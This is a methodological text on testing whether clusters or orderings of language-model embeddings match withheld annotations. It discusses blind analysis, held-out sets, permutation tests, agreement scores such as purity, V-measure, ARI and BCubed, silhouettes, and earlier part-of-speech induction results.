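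The structure can also influence the annotations. El-Assady and colleagues used their reordered matrices to find errors in the labels, a sensible use of the method. But if a researcher corrects labels only where they disagree with the clusters and then rescores the clusters, agreement can only stay the same or rise. Suppose that 270 of 300 instances match and an annotator reviews the other 30. If she finds six wrong labels and corrects them to match the clusters, agreement rises from 90 to 92 percent. She has not checked the 270 matching instances, where correcting a wrong label would lower the score. A fair review would give her both matching and mismatching instances in random order, without showing her the clusters.

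In *Metaphor Tracer* (2026), the human markings predate the instrument, so its output cannot have influenced the annotators. But anyone who designs an instrument after the markings exist can adjust it to fit them.

### What the labyrinthus study held out

In *Embedded in the Labyrinth*, Kaše, Lang and Pavlas (2025) studied the Latin word *labyrinthus*, whose uses range from the Cretan myth to the anatomy of the inner ear. Experts on the team read a sample of sentences and designed six categories. A language model, Llama 4 Scout, then assigned one category to each occurrence of the word, and the researchers trained classifiers to predict these labels from different kinds of embedding.

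Kaše and colleagues ran a large search. The abstract mentions 64 kinds of embedding, while the full text lists 82. The difference of 18 matches the number of variants from a version of Latin BERT that the team had fine-tuned to distinguish word senses. Including combinations of embeddings, there were 186 different inputs. The team tried four types of classifier on each input, for 744 pairings, and trained every pairing ten times. The best pairing had an average F1 score of 0.68, where 1 means perfect prediction of every category.

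The paper does not describe a set of instances reserved for scoring the winner after this search. Ten training runs reduce the effect of luck in any single run, but a pairing that happens to suit these sentences can keep that advantage in all ten. The winning pairing would therefore probably score a little lower on new sentences.

Kaše and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model for both annotation and evaluation risked "circular validation", so they labelled 100 instances by hand and tested the six best classifiers against those labels. The classifiers identified the anatomical sense most easily, but often confused the mythological and literal senses with the metaphorical ones. This check guards against errors that the classifiers learned from the language model. It guards less well against the effects of searching for the best classifiers, because the language model's labels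 had already determined which six were tested.

The paper describes its work as exploratory and is open about training classifiers, so it makes no claim about label-free structure. But a follow-up could use the labels indirectly. The best input included embeddings from layer 8 of XLM-R, a multilingual model. If another researcher clustered the same instances at layer 8 and found that the clusters matched the senses, the choice of layer would have depended on the labels even though the clustering algorithm used none.

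### Blind analysis

Blind analysis addresses this problem. Some areas of particle physics and cosmology already considered it essential in 2015, when the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended it to other sciences in a *Nature* essay. As Stanford News (2015) describes it, a computer holds the true results but shows the researchers a version with added noise, a systematic bias or scrambled labels. The researchers make their analytic decisions without knowing which ones favour their hypothesis, and only then see the true results. They may then analyse the data further, but must report that work as "post-blind", which makes it less credible.

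Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends the same approach for psychology, with a data manager who blinds the data and an analyst who designs the analysis. For "run", the manager would keep the tags and give the analyst the embeddings with a scrambled copy of the tags. The analyst can use the copy to check that the scoring program works and to see what scores to expect by chance. Once the clusters are final, the manager hands over the real tags.

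Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before the analysis, serves a similar purpose but leaves less room to react to surprises. An analyst may discover that two coordinates with enormous values dominate all the distances. If she is blinded, she can standardise the coordinates, since she doesn't know whether this will improve or worsen the match with the annotations. She would have to justify the same step as a deviation under a strict preregistered plan.

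Either way, the plan has to cover everything that could affect the score. For the check on "run", this includes:

- the version of the model, and the layer or layers
- the rule for collecting and excluding instances
- any standardisation of the vectors, and the distance measure
- the clustering algorithm, the rule for the number of clusters and the treatment of random seeds
- the set of tags and the agreement score.

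A researcher with no good reason to prefer one layer can commit to averaging the score over all 12, which gives her one result to test. She can also use a layer from earlier studies, but those studies probably used labels to choose it. If they used the same corpus as she does, often SemCor for English word senses, her test partly repeats theirs and isn't fully independent.

### Development and test sets

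Fixing everything in advance is difficult when nobody knows which settings work. The alternative is to choose settings using some labels and keep others for the final test.

Mosolova and colleagues built such a pair of sets from SemCor. For nouns, verbs and adjectives separately, they drew lemmas at random until they had about 10,000 instances, excluding only lemmas that occurred once. They then split the lemmas into a development set and a test set that shared no lemmas and had similar numbers of instances and levels of ambiguity. They tried every layer on the development set and used the best one on the test set. Their best fully unsupervised system scored slightly below the baseline of one cluster per lemma on the test set.

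Separating the lemmas matters because each word has its own peculiarities. Suppose baseball reports supply many of the instances of "run", and layer 9 happens to separate baseball from everything else. If a researcher splits the instances of "run" evenly between the two sets, layer 9 will do well in both, and its success will look general. She can test whether her choice of layer carries over to other words by choosing it using "play", "cut" and "walk", then evaluating it on "run".

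Documents can also connect the two sets, because instances from one article share a topic and a style. To avoid the equivalent problem in brain scans, Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend keeping each scanning run within one half of the data, so that similarities between neighbouring measurements cannot link the halves.

Using some labels to choose settings leaves fewer for the test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe the data used for selection as "used up". They suggest cross-validation as a partial solution, in which the researcher repeats the analysis with a different part of the data held out each time. She has to choose the settings again in every round, because choosing the layer once from all the labels and cross-validating only the last step would repeat the mistake in the brain-scan example.

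A poor score on the test set is also harder to interpret. The model may not separate the uses of "run", or the layer that works best for other words may just work badly for this one.

### Shuffling the labels and repeating the search

A researcher who has only one sample and has already compared every layer with the tags can still correct for the search if she can reproduce it exactly. According to Kriegeskorte and colleagues, a valid test on the same data must account for how often the same search would find an equally strong effect in pure noise.

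A permutation test does this by shuffling the labels. Suppose that there are 40 instances of "run", 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and that the program divides them into two clusters of 20 at each of 12 layers. The score is the number of instances that agree with the tags, after matching the clusters to the tags in the more favourable way, so it can never be below 20. The best layer is layer 5, with 28. The researcher then proceeds as follows:

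1. Shuffle the 40 tags among the instances, leaving the embeddings and clusters unchanged.
2. Score all 12 layers against the shuffled tags and write down the highest score.
3. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Count how many of the 999 highest scores are at least 28.

The table shows invented results for four of the layers, with the highest score over all 12 in the last column.

| Tags | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 | Highest of 12 |
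|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 24 | 28 | 26 | 22 | 28 |
| Shuffle 1 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Shuffle 2 | 26 | 24 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Shuffle 3 | 20 | 22 | 22 | 26 | 26 |

If m is the number of shuffles that reach the real score and B is the total number of shuffles, the p-value is

p = (m + 1) / (B + 1)

Suppose that 129 of the 999 shuffles produce a score of 28 or more at some layer. The p-value is 130/1,000, or 0.13, which is weak evidence. A researcher who tested layer 5 alone would get about 0.026 and report a success. If the 12 layers were independent, the chance of at least one reaching 28 would be about 27 percent. The permutation test gives a lower figure because it scores every layer against the same shuffled tags, so layers with similar clusters tend to score high on the same shuffles. The researcher does not have to estimate how strongly the layers are related.

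*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the number of shuffles limits only the precision of the test. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is below 0.05 when B is 20. Testing label-free clusters takes little computation because the program computes them once and repeats only the scoring. A supervised projection, however, has to be fitted again after every shuffle. The test must also include every setting the researcher tried. If she tried three distance measures but reports only one, the p-value will be too small. If she chose between settings by looking at pictures, no program can repeat her judgment for each of 999 shuffles.

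If the sample contains many different words, shuffling all the tags together breaks the link between each word and its usual part of speech, so clusters that only group identical spellings would pass easily. Shuffling tags only among instances of the same word form preserves that link and tests whether the clusters reflect anything more.

Shuffled labels also cannot show whether the model learned the structure in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing the model with a copy whose weights are random. The harder cases, according to the paper, are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in the random network. Attributing a match to what BERT learned from text therefore requires comparisons with both shuffled labels and a random network.

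### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

A related problem arises even without annotations. If a researcher clusters the embeddings and then tests for a difference between the average vectors of two clusters, the averages will almost always differ, because the clustering algorithm put similar vectors together.

In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) drew 100 points from a single two-dimensional cloud of random noise, used an algorithm to divide them into three clusters, and applied a standard test for a difference between two of the clusters. Across 2,000 such datasets, the test gave significant results far too often.

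Splitting the sample did not remove the false positives. Gao and colleagues formed clusters from one half of the points, assigned each point in the other half to the nearest cluster, and tested only the second half. False positives remained because the test still used each point's position both to choose its cluster and to measure the difference between clusters.

Their solution is to compare the observed difference only with datasets that would have led the algorithm to the same clusters. In one of their examples, the centres of two clusters are 4 units apart, and the algorithm would still find the same clusters if they were moved to any distance of 2.8 or more. The corrected test therefore determines how unusual a distance of 4 is among distances of at least 2.8, whereas the ordinary test compares it with all distances, including small ones at which nobody would have tested these clusters.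 The exact calculation assumes independent, normally distributed noise of equal size in every coordinate, which is unlikely to hold for embeddings of words from the same documents. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the approach to k-means.

Withholding the tags avoids this double use of the data. The program assigns each instance to a cluster by its vector, and the researcher checks the assignment against a tag that played no part in it. This is why splitting the data into development and test sets works for tags, even though it fails for differences between average vectors.

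However, agreement with tags does not show that the clusters are separate groups. With k = 2, k-means will split even one continuous cloud in two. If the cloud is longest in the direction from typical nouns to typical verbs, with gerunds and other intermediate cases between them, the two parts will match the tags well even though there is no gap between them. The match would show that part of speech shapes the distances. A claim that the model has two distinct categories would need further evidence, such as the kind of test Gao and colleagues developed.

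### What withholding cannot remove

Hiding the tags prevents the researcher from fitting the structure to them, but it does not remove confounds that affect both the vectors and the tags. Suppose that most of the nouns in a sample of "run" come from sports reports and most of the verbs from novels. If the embeddings group instances by type of text, the clusters will match the part-of-speech tags even though nobody looked at the tags. The match will also pass the permutation test, because the clusters and the tags are associated in this sample. Shuffling the tags separately within each type of text would reveal the problem, but only if the researcher had suspected text type and recorded it for every instance.

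## How is the match between structure and annotations measured?

A researcher who has frozen her clusters and revealed the tags can put the comparison in a table, with a row for each cluster, a column for each tag and a count in each cell. Suppose that a program has divided ten instances of "run", five nouns and five verbs, into two clusters:

| | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 4 | 1 |
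| Cluster 2 | 1 | 4 |

Common scores for these four counts range from 0.28 to 0.80, so a score means little to a reader who does not know how it works. In the formulas, n is the number of instances, n(k) the number in cluster k, n(t) the number with tag t, and n(k, t) the number in cluster k with tag t.

### Purity

Purity gives each cluster the name of its most common tag and counts the instances that fit:

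purity = (1/n) Σₖ maxₜ n(k, t)

In the example, purity is (4 + 4)/10 = 0.80. Purity is also called many-to-one accuracy, because several clusters may take the same tag. Splitting a cluster therefore can never lower purity. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007) point out in *V-Measure* that purity tends to rise with the number of clusters and reaches its maximum when every instance has its own cluster.

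One-to-one accuracy prevents this by letting each tag pair with only one cluster. A program finds the pairing with the most matches, and every instance in a leftover cluster counts as an error. The example still scores 0.80, but ten clusters of one instance each would score 0.20. In *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, Fränti (2026) recommends this score when every instance should matter equally.

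Neither score depends on which labels the mismatched instances have. Suppose three senses of "run" have five instances each, and each of three clusters contains three instances of one sense. The other two instances in a cluster may share a second sense or come one from each of the remaining senses. Purity is 0.60 either way, although each cluster mixes fewer senses in the first case. In an example with the same proportions, Rosenberg and Hirschberg's score is 0.39 for the two-sense clusters and 0.14 for the three-sense clusters.

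### Homogeneity, completeness and V-measure

That score, V-measure, uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the tag of a randomly chosen instance is. With five nouns and five verbs, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. The formulas for the uncertainty before and after learning the instance's cluster are:

H(T) = −Σₜ (n(t)/n) log₂ (n(t)/n)

H(T|K) = −Σₖ Σₜ (n(k, t)/n) log₂ (n(k, t)/n(k))

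Homogeneity is the share of the uncertainty that the clusters remove. Completeness reverses the roles and measures how much the tag reveals about the cluster:

homogeneity = 1 − H(T|K)/H(T)

completeness = 1 − H(K|T)/H(K)

If a denominator is 0, the score is 1 by definition. Homogeneity is perfect when no cluster mixes tags, and completeness is perfect when no tag is spread over several clusters. V-measure is their harmonic mean:

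V = 2 × homogeneity × completeness / (homogeneity + completeness)

In the example, each cluster is 80 percent one tag and 20 percent the other, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the tag. Homogeneity is therefore 0.28. Completeness is also 0.28 because the table is symmetrical, and so is V. These scores are much lower than the purity of 0.80 because clusters unrelated to the tags would still have a purity of 0.50 here, but a homogeneity of 0.

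Reporting homogeneity and completeness separately is often more useful than reporting V alone. If a program divides the verb instances of "run" into running on foot and running a business, homogeneity against part-of-speech tags stays high and completeness falls. If it fails to separate nouns from verbs, both are low.

### The adjusted Rand index

The Rand index is the proportion of pairs of instances on which the clusters and tags agree. They agree on a pair if the two instances share both a cluster and a tag, or share neither. The ten instances in the example form 45 pairs, of which 12 share both and 17 share neither, so the index is 29/45, or 0.64.

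Even unrelated groupings agree on many pairs. When there are many small groups, almost every pair is apart in both groupings, and Fränti warns that the index then comes close to 1 for nearly any reasonable clustering. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

ARI = (Rand − expected Rand) / (1 − expected Rand)

The expected value depends on what "by chance" means. *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) describes the usual model, which draws both groupings at random but keeps the number and sizes of the groups. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) works out two alternatives, one that keeps only the number of groups and one that draws from all possible groupings. The usual model suits a check with frozen clusters, because shuffling the tags changes neither the cluster sizes nor the number of nouns and verbs.

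Under this model, the expected Rand index in the example is 0.51, so

ARI = (0.644 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.28

An ARI of 0 means chance-level agreement, and *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) notes that the index can also be negative. For example, if each cluster had three instances of one tag and two of the other, ARI would be −0.08.

Large groups dominate the ARI because they contain most of the pairs. Suppose that, of 100 instances of "run", 80 refer to baseball scores, 10 to political campaigns and 10 to unbroken sequences. The program puts the baseball instances in one cluster and the other 20 in a second. The ARI is 0.95, even though the program has not separated the campaigns from the sequences at all. Fränti prefers a score that counts whole groups in such cases, because it is easier to interpret. His centroid index counts the clusters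 that are in the wrong place, and a generalised version would count one unmatched sense here.

*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) recommends ARI when the annotated groups are large and similar in size. For unequal groups, some of them small, it recommends adjusted mutual information (AMI), an entropy-based score corrected for chance. By this rule, ARI suits a balanced sample of nouns and verbs, and AMI suits most sets of sense labels, since a few senses usually account for most of a word's instances.

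### The BCubed F-score

BCubed starts from single instances. An instance's precision is the share of its cluster that has its tag, and its recall is the share of its tag that is in its cluster. For an instance with tag t in cluster k:

precision = n(k, t)/n(k)

recall = n(k, t)/n(t)

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each of the four nouns in cluster 1 has a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 4/5. The noun in cluster 2 has 1/5 for both. The verbs have the same scores with the clusters reversed, so the average F is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Some researchers average each instance's F, and others average precision and recall first and then combine them. The two methods give the same result here but can differ on real data.

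In *Bcubed revisited*, Van Heusden, Kamps and Marx (2024) argue that BCubed F is too high because it counts every instance as a correct member of its own cluster. If there are only two instances and they share a tag, separating them is the only possible grouping error, yet BCubed F is still 0.67. They also scored all 16,384 ways of cutting a row of 15 items into consecutive groups against a known grouping, and the average BCubed F was 0.65. Their repaired version leaves each instance out of its own calculation, which lowered the average to 0.35.

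### What meaningless groupings score

A trivial baseline is a grouping that uses no information about the instances, such as putting them all in one cluster or each in its own. Any score for a real clustering needs to be compared with the scores of these baselines. The table gives the baseline scores for the ten instances of "run", along with the average score over all ways of dividing the instances into two clusters of five.

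| Grouping | Purity | ARI | V-measure | BCubed F | Repaired BCubed F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, split 4/1 and 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Two random clusters of five | 0.64 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Ten clusters of one | 1.00 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0 |
| One cluster of ten | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Ten single-instance clusters score higher than the real clustering on purity and V-measure. The real clustering scores only 0.01 higher than no clustering on BCubed F. The repair solves the problem for single-instance clusters but not for the single large cluster, which scores slightly higher than the real clustering. Only ARI gives all three meaningless groupings the same score.

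The same thing happens with real data. Mosolova and colleagues asked language models to sort sentences by word sense on the test collection from the 2010 competition. Putting each instance in its own cluster scored a V-measure of 31.7 out of 100, higher than both Llama models they tested (16.5 and 29.4). Putting all instances of a lemma in one cluster scored a V-measure of 0, but it outscored every system in the same comparison on SemCor when measured by BCubed F.

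Researchers who cluster each word separately also have to decide how to average the scores across words. Suppose a word with 300 instances scores 0.50 and a word with two instances scores 1. The plain average is 0.75, but weighting each word by its number of instances gives 0.50. Mosolova and colleagues use the weighted average and criticise an earlier BCubed result of about 80 percent on SemCor nouns for leaving out the weights.

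### Four desirable properties and a fifth

Mosolova and colleagues chose BCubed F partly because of four properties that Amigó and colleagues proposed in 2008:

- Homogeneity: the score should rise when a program splits a mixed cluster into pure ones.
- Completeness: the score should rise when a program merges two clusters that contain only the same tag.
- Rag bag: adding a stray instance to a clean cluster should lower the score more than adding it to a cluster that is already a jumble.
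- Size versus quantity: one small error in a large group should cost less than many small errors in small groups.

They tested several scores on one example for each property. Besides the scores already defined, they included the paired F-score, which combines precision and recall over pairs of instances, and normalised mutual information (NMI). Mutual information is the uncertainty about T that the clusters K remove, H(T) − H(T|K), and NMI divides it by a value based on the two entropies.

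| Score | Homogeneity | Completeness | Rag bag | Size versus quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand index | yes | yes | no | no |
| Paired F-score | yes | yes | no | no |
| NMI | yes | no | no | yes |
| V-measure | yes | yes | no | yes |
| BCubed precision | yes | no | yes | no |
| BCubed recall | no | yes | no | yes |
| BCubed F | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The rag-bag test shows where the scores differ. Suppose one cluster holds four baseball runs, another holds four instances with four different senses, and a ninth instance has a sense found in neither cluster. Adding the ninth instance to either cluster creates four wrong pairs, so the Rand index is 0.72 both times. ARI, which the table leaves out, is also the same both times because it uses the same pair counts. BCubed F is 0.66 if the ninth instance joins the baseball runs and 0.71 if it joins the mixed cluster.

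NMI and V-measure differ in the table because they are normalised differently. NMI is identical to V-measure if it divides by the average of the two entropies. The values Mosolova and colleagues report fit the version that divides by the larger entropy. Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2019), in *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, proved that this version can fail to rise when a clustering improves, and they advise against using it.

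Gösgens and colleagues also object that the four properties omit a constant baseline, which they consider extremely important. A score has a constant baseline if random groupings get the same average score whatever the number and sizes of their clusters. ARI and AMI have this property, but BCubed F, V-measure and the Rand index do not, so a researcher who compares clusterings with one of those three may favour a clustering just because its clusters are small or large.

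This weakens Rosenberg and Hirschberg's claim that V-measure allows comparisons between datasets of any size and with any number of clusters. The formula gives the same result if every count in the table doubles, but the score that a meaningless grouping can reach depends on the sample size. With one cluster per instance and equal numbers of nouns and verbs, V is 0.46 for ten instances and 0.18 for a thousand.

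The choice of score often affects which clustering ranks higher. Gösgens and colleagues ran eight clustering algorithms on 16 datasets and found that ARI and NMI ranked two algorithms in opposite orders in about 16 percent of comparisons. They also compared two algorithms for a news aggregator. One scored higher on AMI and the Rand index and the other on ARI, and an experiment with users supported the ARI ranking. A single product test cannot show which score is best for word senses, where small groups may matter more than they do to news readers.

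No score in the table has all five properties. It is therefore sensible to choose ARI or AMI as the main score before seeing the tags, and to report BCubed F with its trivial baselines for comparison with other studies.

### Scoring distances without clusters

All these scores depend on the boundaries that the clustering algorithm produced. A researcher can avoid this by computing the silhouette on the annotated groups instead. The formula, s = (b − a)/max(a, b), is the same one that helps to choose the number of clusters, but here a is an instance's average distance to the other instances with the same tag, and b is its average distance to the instances of the nearest other tag.

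Suppose that in the ten-instance example, two instances are 0.2 apart if they are in the same cluster and 0.8 apart if they are not. A noun in cluster 1 is on average 0.35 from the other nouns and 0.68 from the verbs, so its silhouette is 0.49. The noun in cluster 2 is on average 0.80 from the other nouns and 0.32 from the verbs, so its silhouette is −0.60. The average over all ten instances is 0.27, which means the clusters match the tags only loosely. The clusters themselves are compact and well separated, with a silhouette of 0.75.

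The silhouette works best for compact groups, and annotated groups need not be compact. Suppose that the nouns lie at one point and the verbs form two equal, tight clumps on opposite sides of it, each 5 units away. In a large sample, a verb is on average about 5 units from the other verbs, because half of them are in its own clump and half are 10 units away. It is also 5 units from the nouns, so its silhouette is close to 0 even though no noun is near a verb. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, describe this problem in biology, where researchers score embeddings of cells against labels for cell type. They found that ARI and NMI, calculated after clustering, ranked the embeddings more reliably than the silhouette did.

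With three or more groups, the word "nearest" in the definition of b causes another problem. Suppose that instances of the same sense of "run" are 2 units apart. Baseball runs and cricket runs are 3 units apart, and both are 10 units from political campaigns. The pooled silhouette, which includes all three groups at once, gives these averages:

- baseball runs: (3 − 2)/3 = 0.33
- cricket runs: (3 − 2)/3 = 0.33
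- political campaigns: (10 − 2)/10 = 0.80

Baseball's low score does not reflect its clear separation from politics. With groups of equal size, the overall average is 0.49, whereas baseball and cricket alone would average 0.33. Adding the campaigns therefore raises the score without making the two sports any easier to separate. If the researcher then adds a fourth sense 3 units from the campaigns, the campaigns' score drops to 0.33, although their distances to the sports instances have not changed.

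Marques and colleagues avoid this by calculating a separate silhouette for every pair of groups. In the example, baseball against cricket scores 0.33, and either sport against politics scores 0.80. Adding another group creates new pairs but doesn't change the existing scores.

Pooling is also risky when a researcher hopes for a low score, for example to show that instances from different sources are well mixed. Suppose the sources are two newspapers and two novelists, and the two newspapers overlap completely, as do the two novelists. Every instance has another source close by, so the pooled silhouette is near 0 even if the newspapers are far from the novelists. Rautenstrauch and Ohler call this the nearest-cluster issue. In data on human breast tissue, a silhouette-based score for mixing ranked the embeddings in reverse order, placing the worst first. Rautenstrauch and Ohler recommend redefining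 b as the average distance to the instances of all other groups.

Scoring every pair of the 17 Universal Dependencies tags produces 136 scores, and a few pairs will look well separated by luck. The researcher should choose the pairs of interest in advance or correct for the number of comparisons. The toolkit by Marques and colleagues has no built-in significance test, but shuffling the tags and recalculating the silhouette would provide one.

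### Scoring an order by its neighbours

A reordered matrix gives a sequence of instances, and cutting it into groups requires a choice of boundaries. Counting neighbours with equal tags makes this unnecessary. Suppose that a program has ordered the ten instances of "run" without the tags, and that the tags turn out to be

N N N N V N V V V V

There are nine pairs of neighbours, and six of them have equal tags. If the order had no connection with part of speech, the expected number would be

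Σₜ n(t) (n(t) − 1) / n = (5 × 4 + 5 × 4)/10 = 4

To judge whether six is surprising, we can count unbroken stretches of one tag. This order has four: NNNN, V, N and VVVV. With two tags, fewer stretches always mean more equal neighbours. Statisticians call a stretch a run, and the method the runs test. There are 252 ways to arrange five Ns and five Vs:

| Number of stretches | Equal neighbours | Arrangements |
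|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 32 |
| 5 or more | 5 or fewer | 210 |

Of the 252 possible arrangements, 42 have four stretches or fewer, so p is about 0.17. An order that looks almost perfect is therefore weak evidence in such a small sample. A perfect order would have p = 2/252, or about 0.008, but swapping the two instances at the boundary raises it to 0.17. With 50 nouns and 50 verbs, the same proportion of equal neighbours, 66 out of 99, would give p < 0.001.

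The count depends only on whether neighbouring words have the same tag. An order with 25 nouns, 25 verbs, 25 nouns and 25 verbs has 96 equal neighbours, just two fewer than a perfect order, even though each tag is split into two blocks. Tolerating such splits is useful when part of speech is one of several influences on the order. But a researcher who claims that the matrix has a single block of nouns also needs to show that the nouns are not split.

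With more than two tags, neighbours with the same tag are still easy to count, but the table of arrangements becomes long, so a permutation test is more practical.

### When is shuffling the labels fair?

Shuffling the tags assumes that every arrangement of them is equally likely if the structure is unrelated to the tags. This assumption is reasonable for instances of one word from separate documents, but it fails when instances within a group resemble each other for another reason and also tend to share a tag.

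Spelling is the most common reason. Suppose the sample has 50 instances of "run", 40 of them nouns, and 50 of "play", 10 of them nouns. A program that responds only to spelling puts each word in its own cluster, so purity is 0.80, as in the ten-instance example. If the researcher shuffles all 100 tags freely, fewer than one shuffle in a million will match the clusters this well. She would conclude that the clusters reflect part of speech, although the program never separated a noun from a verb with the same spelling.

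If the program shuffles tags only within each word, every shuffle leaves 40 nouns in the first cluster and 10 in the second. Every shuffle then gets the same score as the real tags, so the p-value is 1. To get a low p-value, the clusters or the order must separate nouns from verbs within at least some words. The test therefore needs words that occur with both tags, because shuffling changes nothing for a word that is always a noun.

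Words with only one tag need a different test. Suppose the sample has four words that are always nouns and four that are always verbs, with 25 instances of each word, and the two clusters separate the nouns from the verbs perfectly. If each word's instances stay together only because they are spelled alike, the result contains eight independent placements, one per word, rather than 200. The program should therefore shuffle tags among whole words, giving all 25 instances of a word the same new tag. There are 70 ways to choose which four words are nouns. Two of them match the clusters perfectly, because the clusters have no names and either can hold the nouns, so p = 2/70, or about 0.03.

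With three nouns and three verbs, there would be only 20 ways to assign the labels to the words, so even a perfect match would have p = 0.10. Collecting thousands more instances of the same six words would not lower this p-value, but adding new words would.

Documents can create the same dependence among instances of a single word. If one match report contributes 15 baseball instances of "run", the program may group them because they share a topic and style. Marques and colleagues keep only the first occurrence of a word in each document, which removes this source of similarity but shrinks the sample. A researcher who needs all the instances can shuffle the tags by whole documents if each document uses the word with only one tag, or within documents if most of them contain both tags.

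## Do label-free clusters match parts of speech, and which is wrong when they differ?

Long before contextual embeddings existed, researchers used programs to sort the words of an untagged text into groups, then compared the groups with withheld part-of-speech tags. This task is called part-of-speech induction. The best programs reached a purity of about 80 percent on English news text, but a program can score that high without separating the noun "run" from the verb "run".

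### Two decades of part-of-speech induction

*Two Decades of Unsupervised POS Induction* (Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman, 2010) compared seven programs on the Wall Street Journal section of the Penn Treebank, which has about a million words and 45 tags, including punctuation tags.

The oldest program, Brown clustering from 1992, puts every occurrence of a word form in the same cluster. It starts with the most common words in clusters of their own, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least reduces how well one word's cluster predicts the next word's cluster. "Monday" and "Tuesday" are likely to end up together because similar words surround them. Clark's program from 2003 works similarly but is more likely to group words with similar spelling.

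Four newer programs are hidden Markov models (HMMs). They model each word as coming from an unseen category that depends on the previous word's category, so they can place "run" in different categories in different sentences. The table gives scores out of 100, with 45 clusters for each induction program.

| Program | Purity | One-to-one accuracy | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters | 14.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
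| Brown clustering (1992) | 67.8 | 50.1 | 63.0 |
| Clark's program (2003) | 71.2 | 53.8 | 65.5 |
| Bayesian HMM, sampling (2007) | 63.2 | 41.5 | 56.2 |
| Bayesian HMM, variational (2007) | 50.2 | 46.5 | 49.2 |
| HMM with sparse categories (2009) | 62.4 | 43.2 | 54.8 |
| HMM with spelling features (2010) | 73.9 | 53.3 | 67.7 |
| Tagger trained on human tags | 97.9 | 97.9 | 96.0 |

Brown clustering took about ten minutes and beat three of the four newer programs on every score. Only the HMM with spelling features rivalled Clark's program, and it needed about 40 hours on 16 processor cores. (The seventh program chose its own number of clusters, 568, so its purity is not comparable.)

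Most of these programs' developers had worked with the same newspaper corpus, which could have inflated the scores. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues therefore ran the programs with unchanged settings on George Orwell's *1984* in eight languages. All the programs did best on English, often by a wide margin, so their designs probably suit English better than other languages. But they scored higher on the English novel than on a newspaper sample of similar size, which suggests they had not been fitted too closely to the newspaper.

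Purity later rose to about 80 percent. Stratos (2018), in *Mutual Information Maximization for Simple and Accurate Part-Of-Speech Induction*, trained two predictors together. One predicts a word's category from the two words on either side, and the other predicts it from the word itself, including its letters. Training pushes the predictions to match, and also to spread words over many categories, since they would otherwise match if every word went in the same one. The program averaged 78.1 percent over ten runs, with a best result of 80.1.

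Stratos chose the settings by their accuracy on these same tags. With one or three context words on each side instead of two, the best result fell to 75.9. The competing programs had the same advantage, so the comparison is reasonable, but all the scores are probably somewhat too high. The number of clusters also came from the tagset.

### Why words alone score so well

Most English words nearly always have the same tag. Jurafsky and Martin report that giving each word its most common tag is about 92 percent accurate, so a program that grouped words perfectly by their usual tag would have a purity of about 92 percent. It would score well above any induction program without using the rest of the sentence. Learning to recognise every exception could add only about 8 points.

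Several of the best programs assign a word's category without using the rest of the sentence. Stratos used context during training, but the finished program assigns a category from the word alone, and adding the context predictor at that stage did not help. *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax* (Gupta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) lists a 2012 program that scored 80.2 percent while giving all instances of a word the same tag. The paper treats that program as a special case for this reason, but Brown clustering and Stratos's program have the same limitation.

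Ambiguous words are a harder test. Suppose a researcher collects 100 instances each of ten words such as "run", "play" and "cut", and each word has one tag in 60 instances and another in the remaining 40. Grouping by word then gives a purity of only 60 percent, so a program has to use context to do much better. Shuffling the tags within each word shows what the program could score by chance.

Embeddings that store one vector per word cannot separate a word's noun uses from its verb uses, and their clusters may make parts of speech look more distinct than they are. In *Unsupervised POS Induction with Word Embeddings*, Lin, Ammar and colleagues (2015) found that the five words nearest the centre of their verb category were "entails", "aspires", "attaches", "foresees" and "deems". They suggest that these words are central because they are almost always verbs, whereas a verb for a physical action,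 such as "bite", is often a noun too.

A word's noun and verb uses do have different contexts. In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained embeddings on Wikipedia with and without automatic part-of-speech tags attached to the words. With tags, the verb "run" and the noun "run" got separate vectors. In one typical setting, the correlation with human ratings of verb similarity was 0.303 for the tagged vectors and 0.270 for the untagged ones. Averaging each word's tagged vectors back together removed most of the gain. However, the tagged vectors could not be used in a label-free check, because the tags determined which instances of a word contributed to each vector.

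### Clustering BERT's embeddings

Gupta and colleagues averaged each word's contextual embeddings across the layers of multilingual BERT, then ran k-means with 45 clusters on the Wall Street Journal corpus. The clusters had a purity of 72.4 percent. Stratos had run k-means on the same corpus with GloVe vectors, an older type with one vector per word, and reached only 32.6 percent.

How embeddings are trained explains part of this gap. GloVe places "made" close to "making" and "make", which are related in meaning, but also close to "that" and "they". Lin and colleagues trained embeddings with one vector per word, using different amounts of context, and found that a context of one word on each side gave the best match with part-of-speech tags in eight languages. Wider contexts produced vectors with less grammatical information.

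The rise from 32.6 to 72.4 does not by itself show that BERT separates the uses of ambiguous words. The score could rise just as much if BERT's vectors reflected only each word's usual part of speech, but more clearly than GloVe's do.

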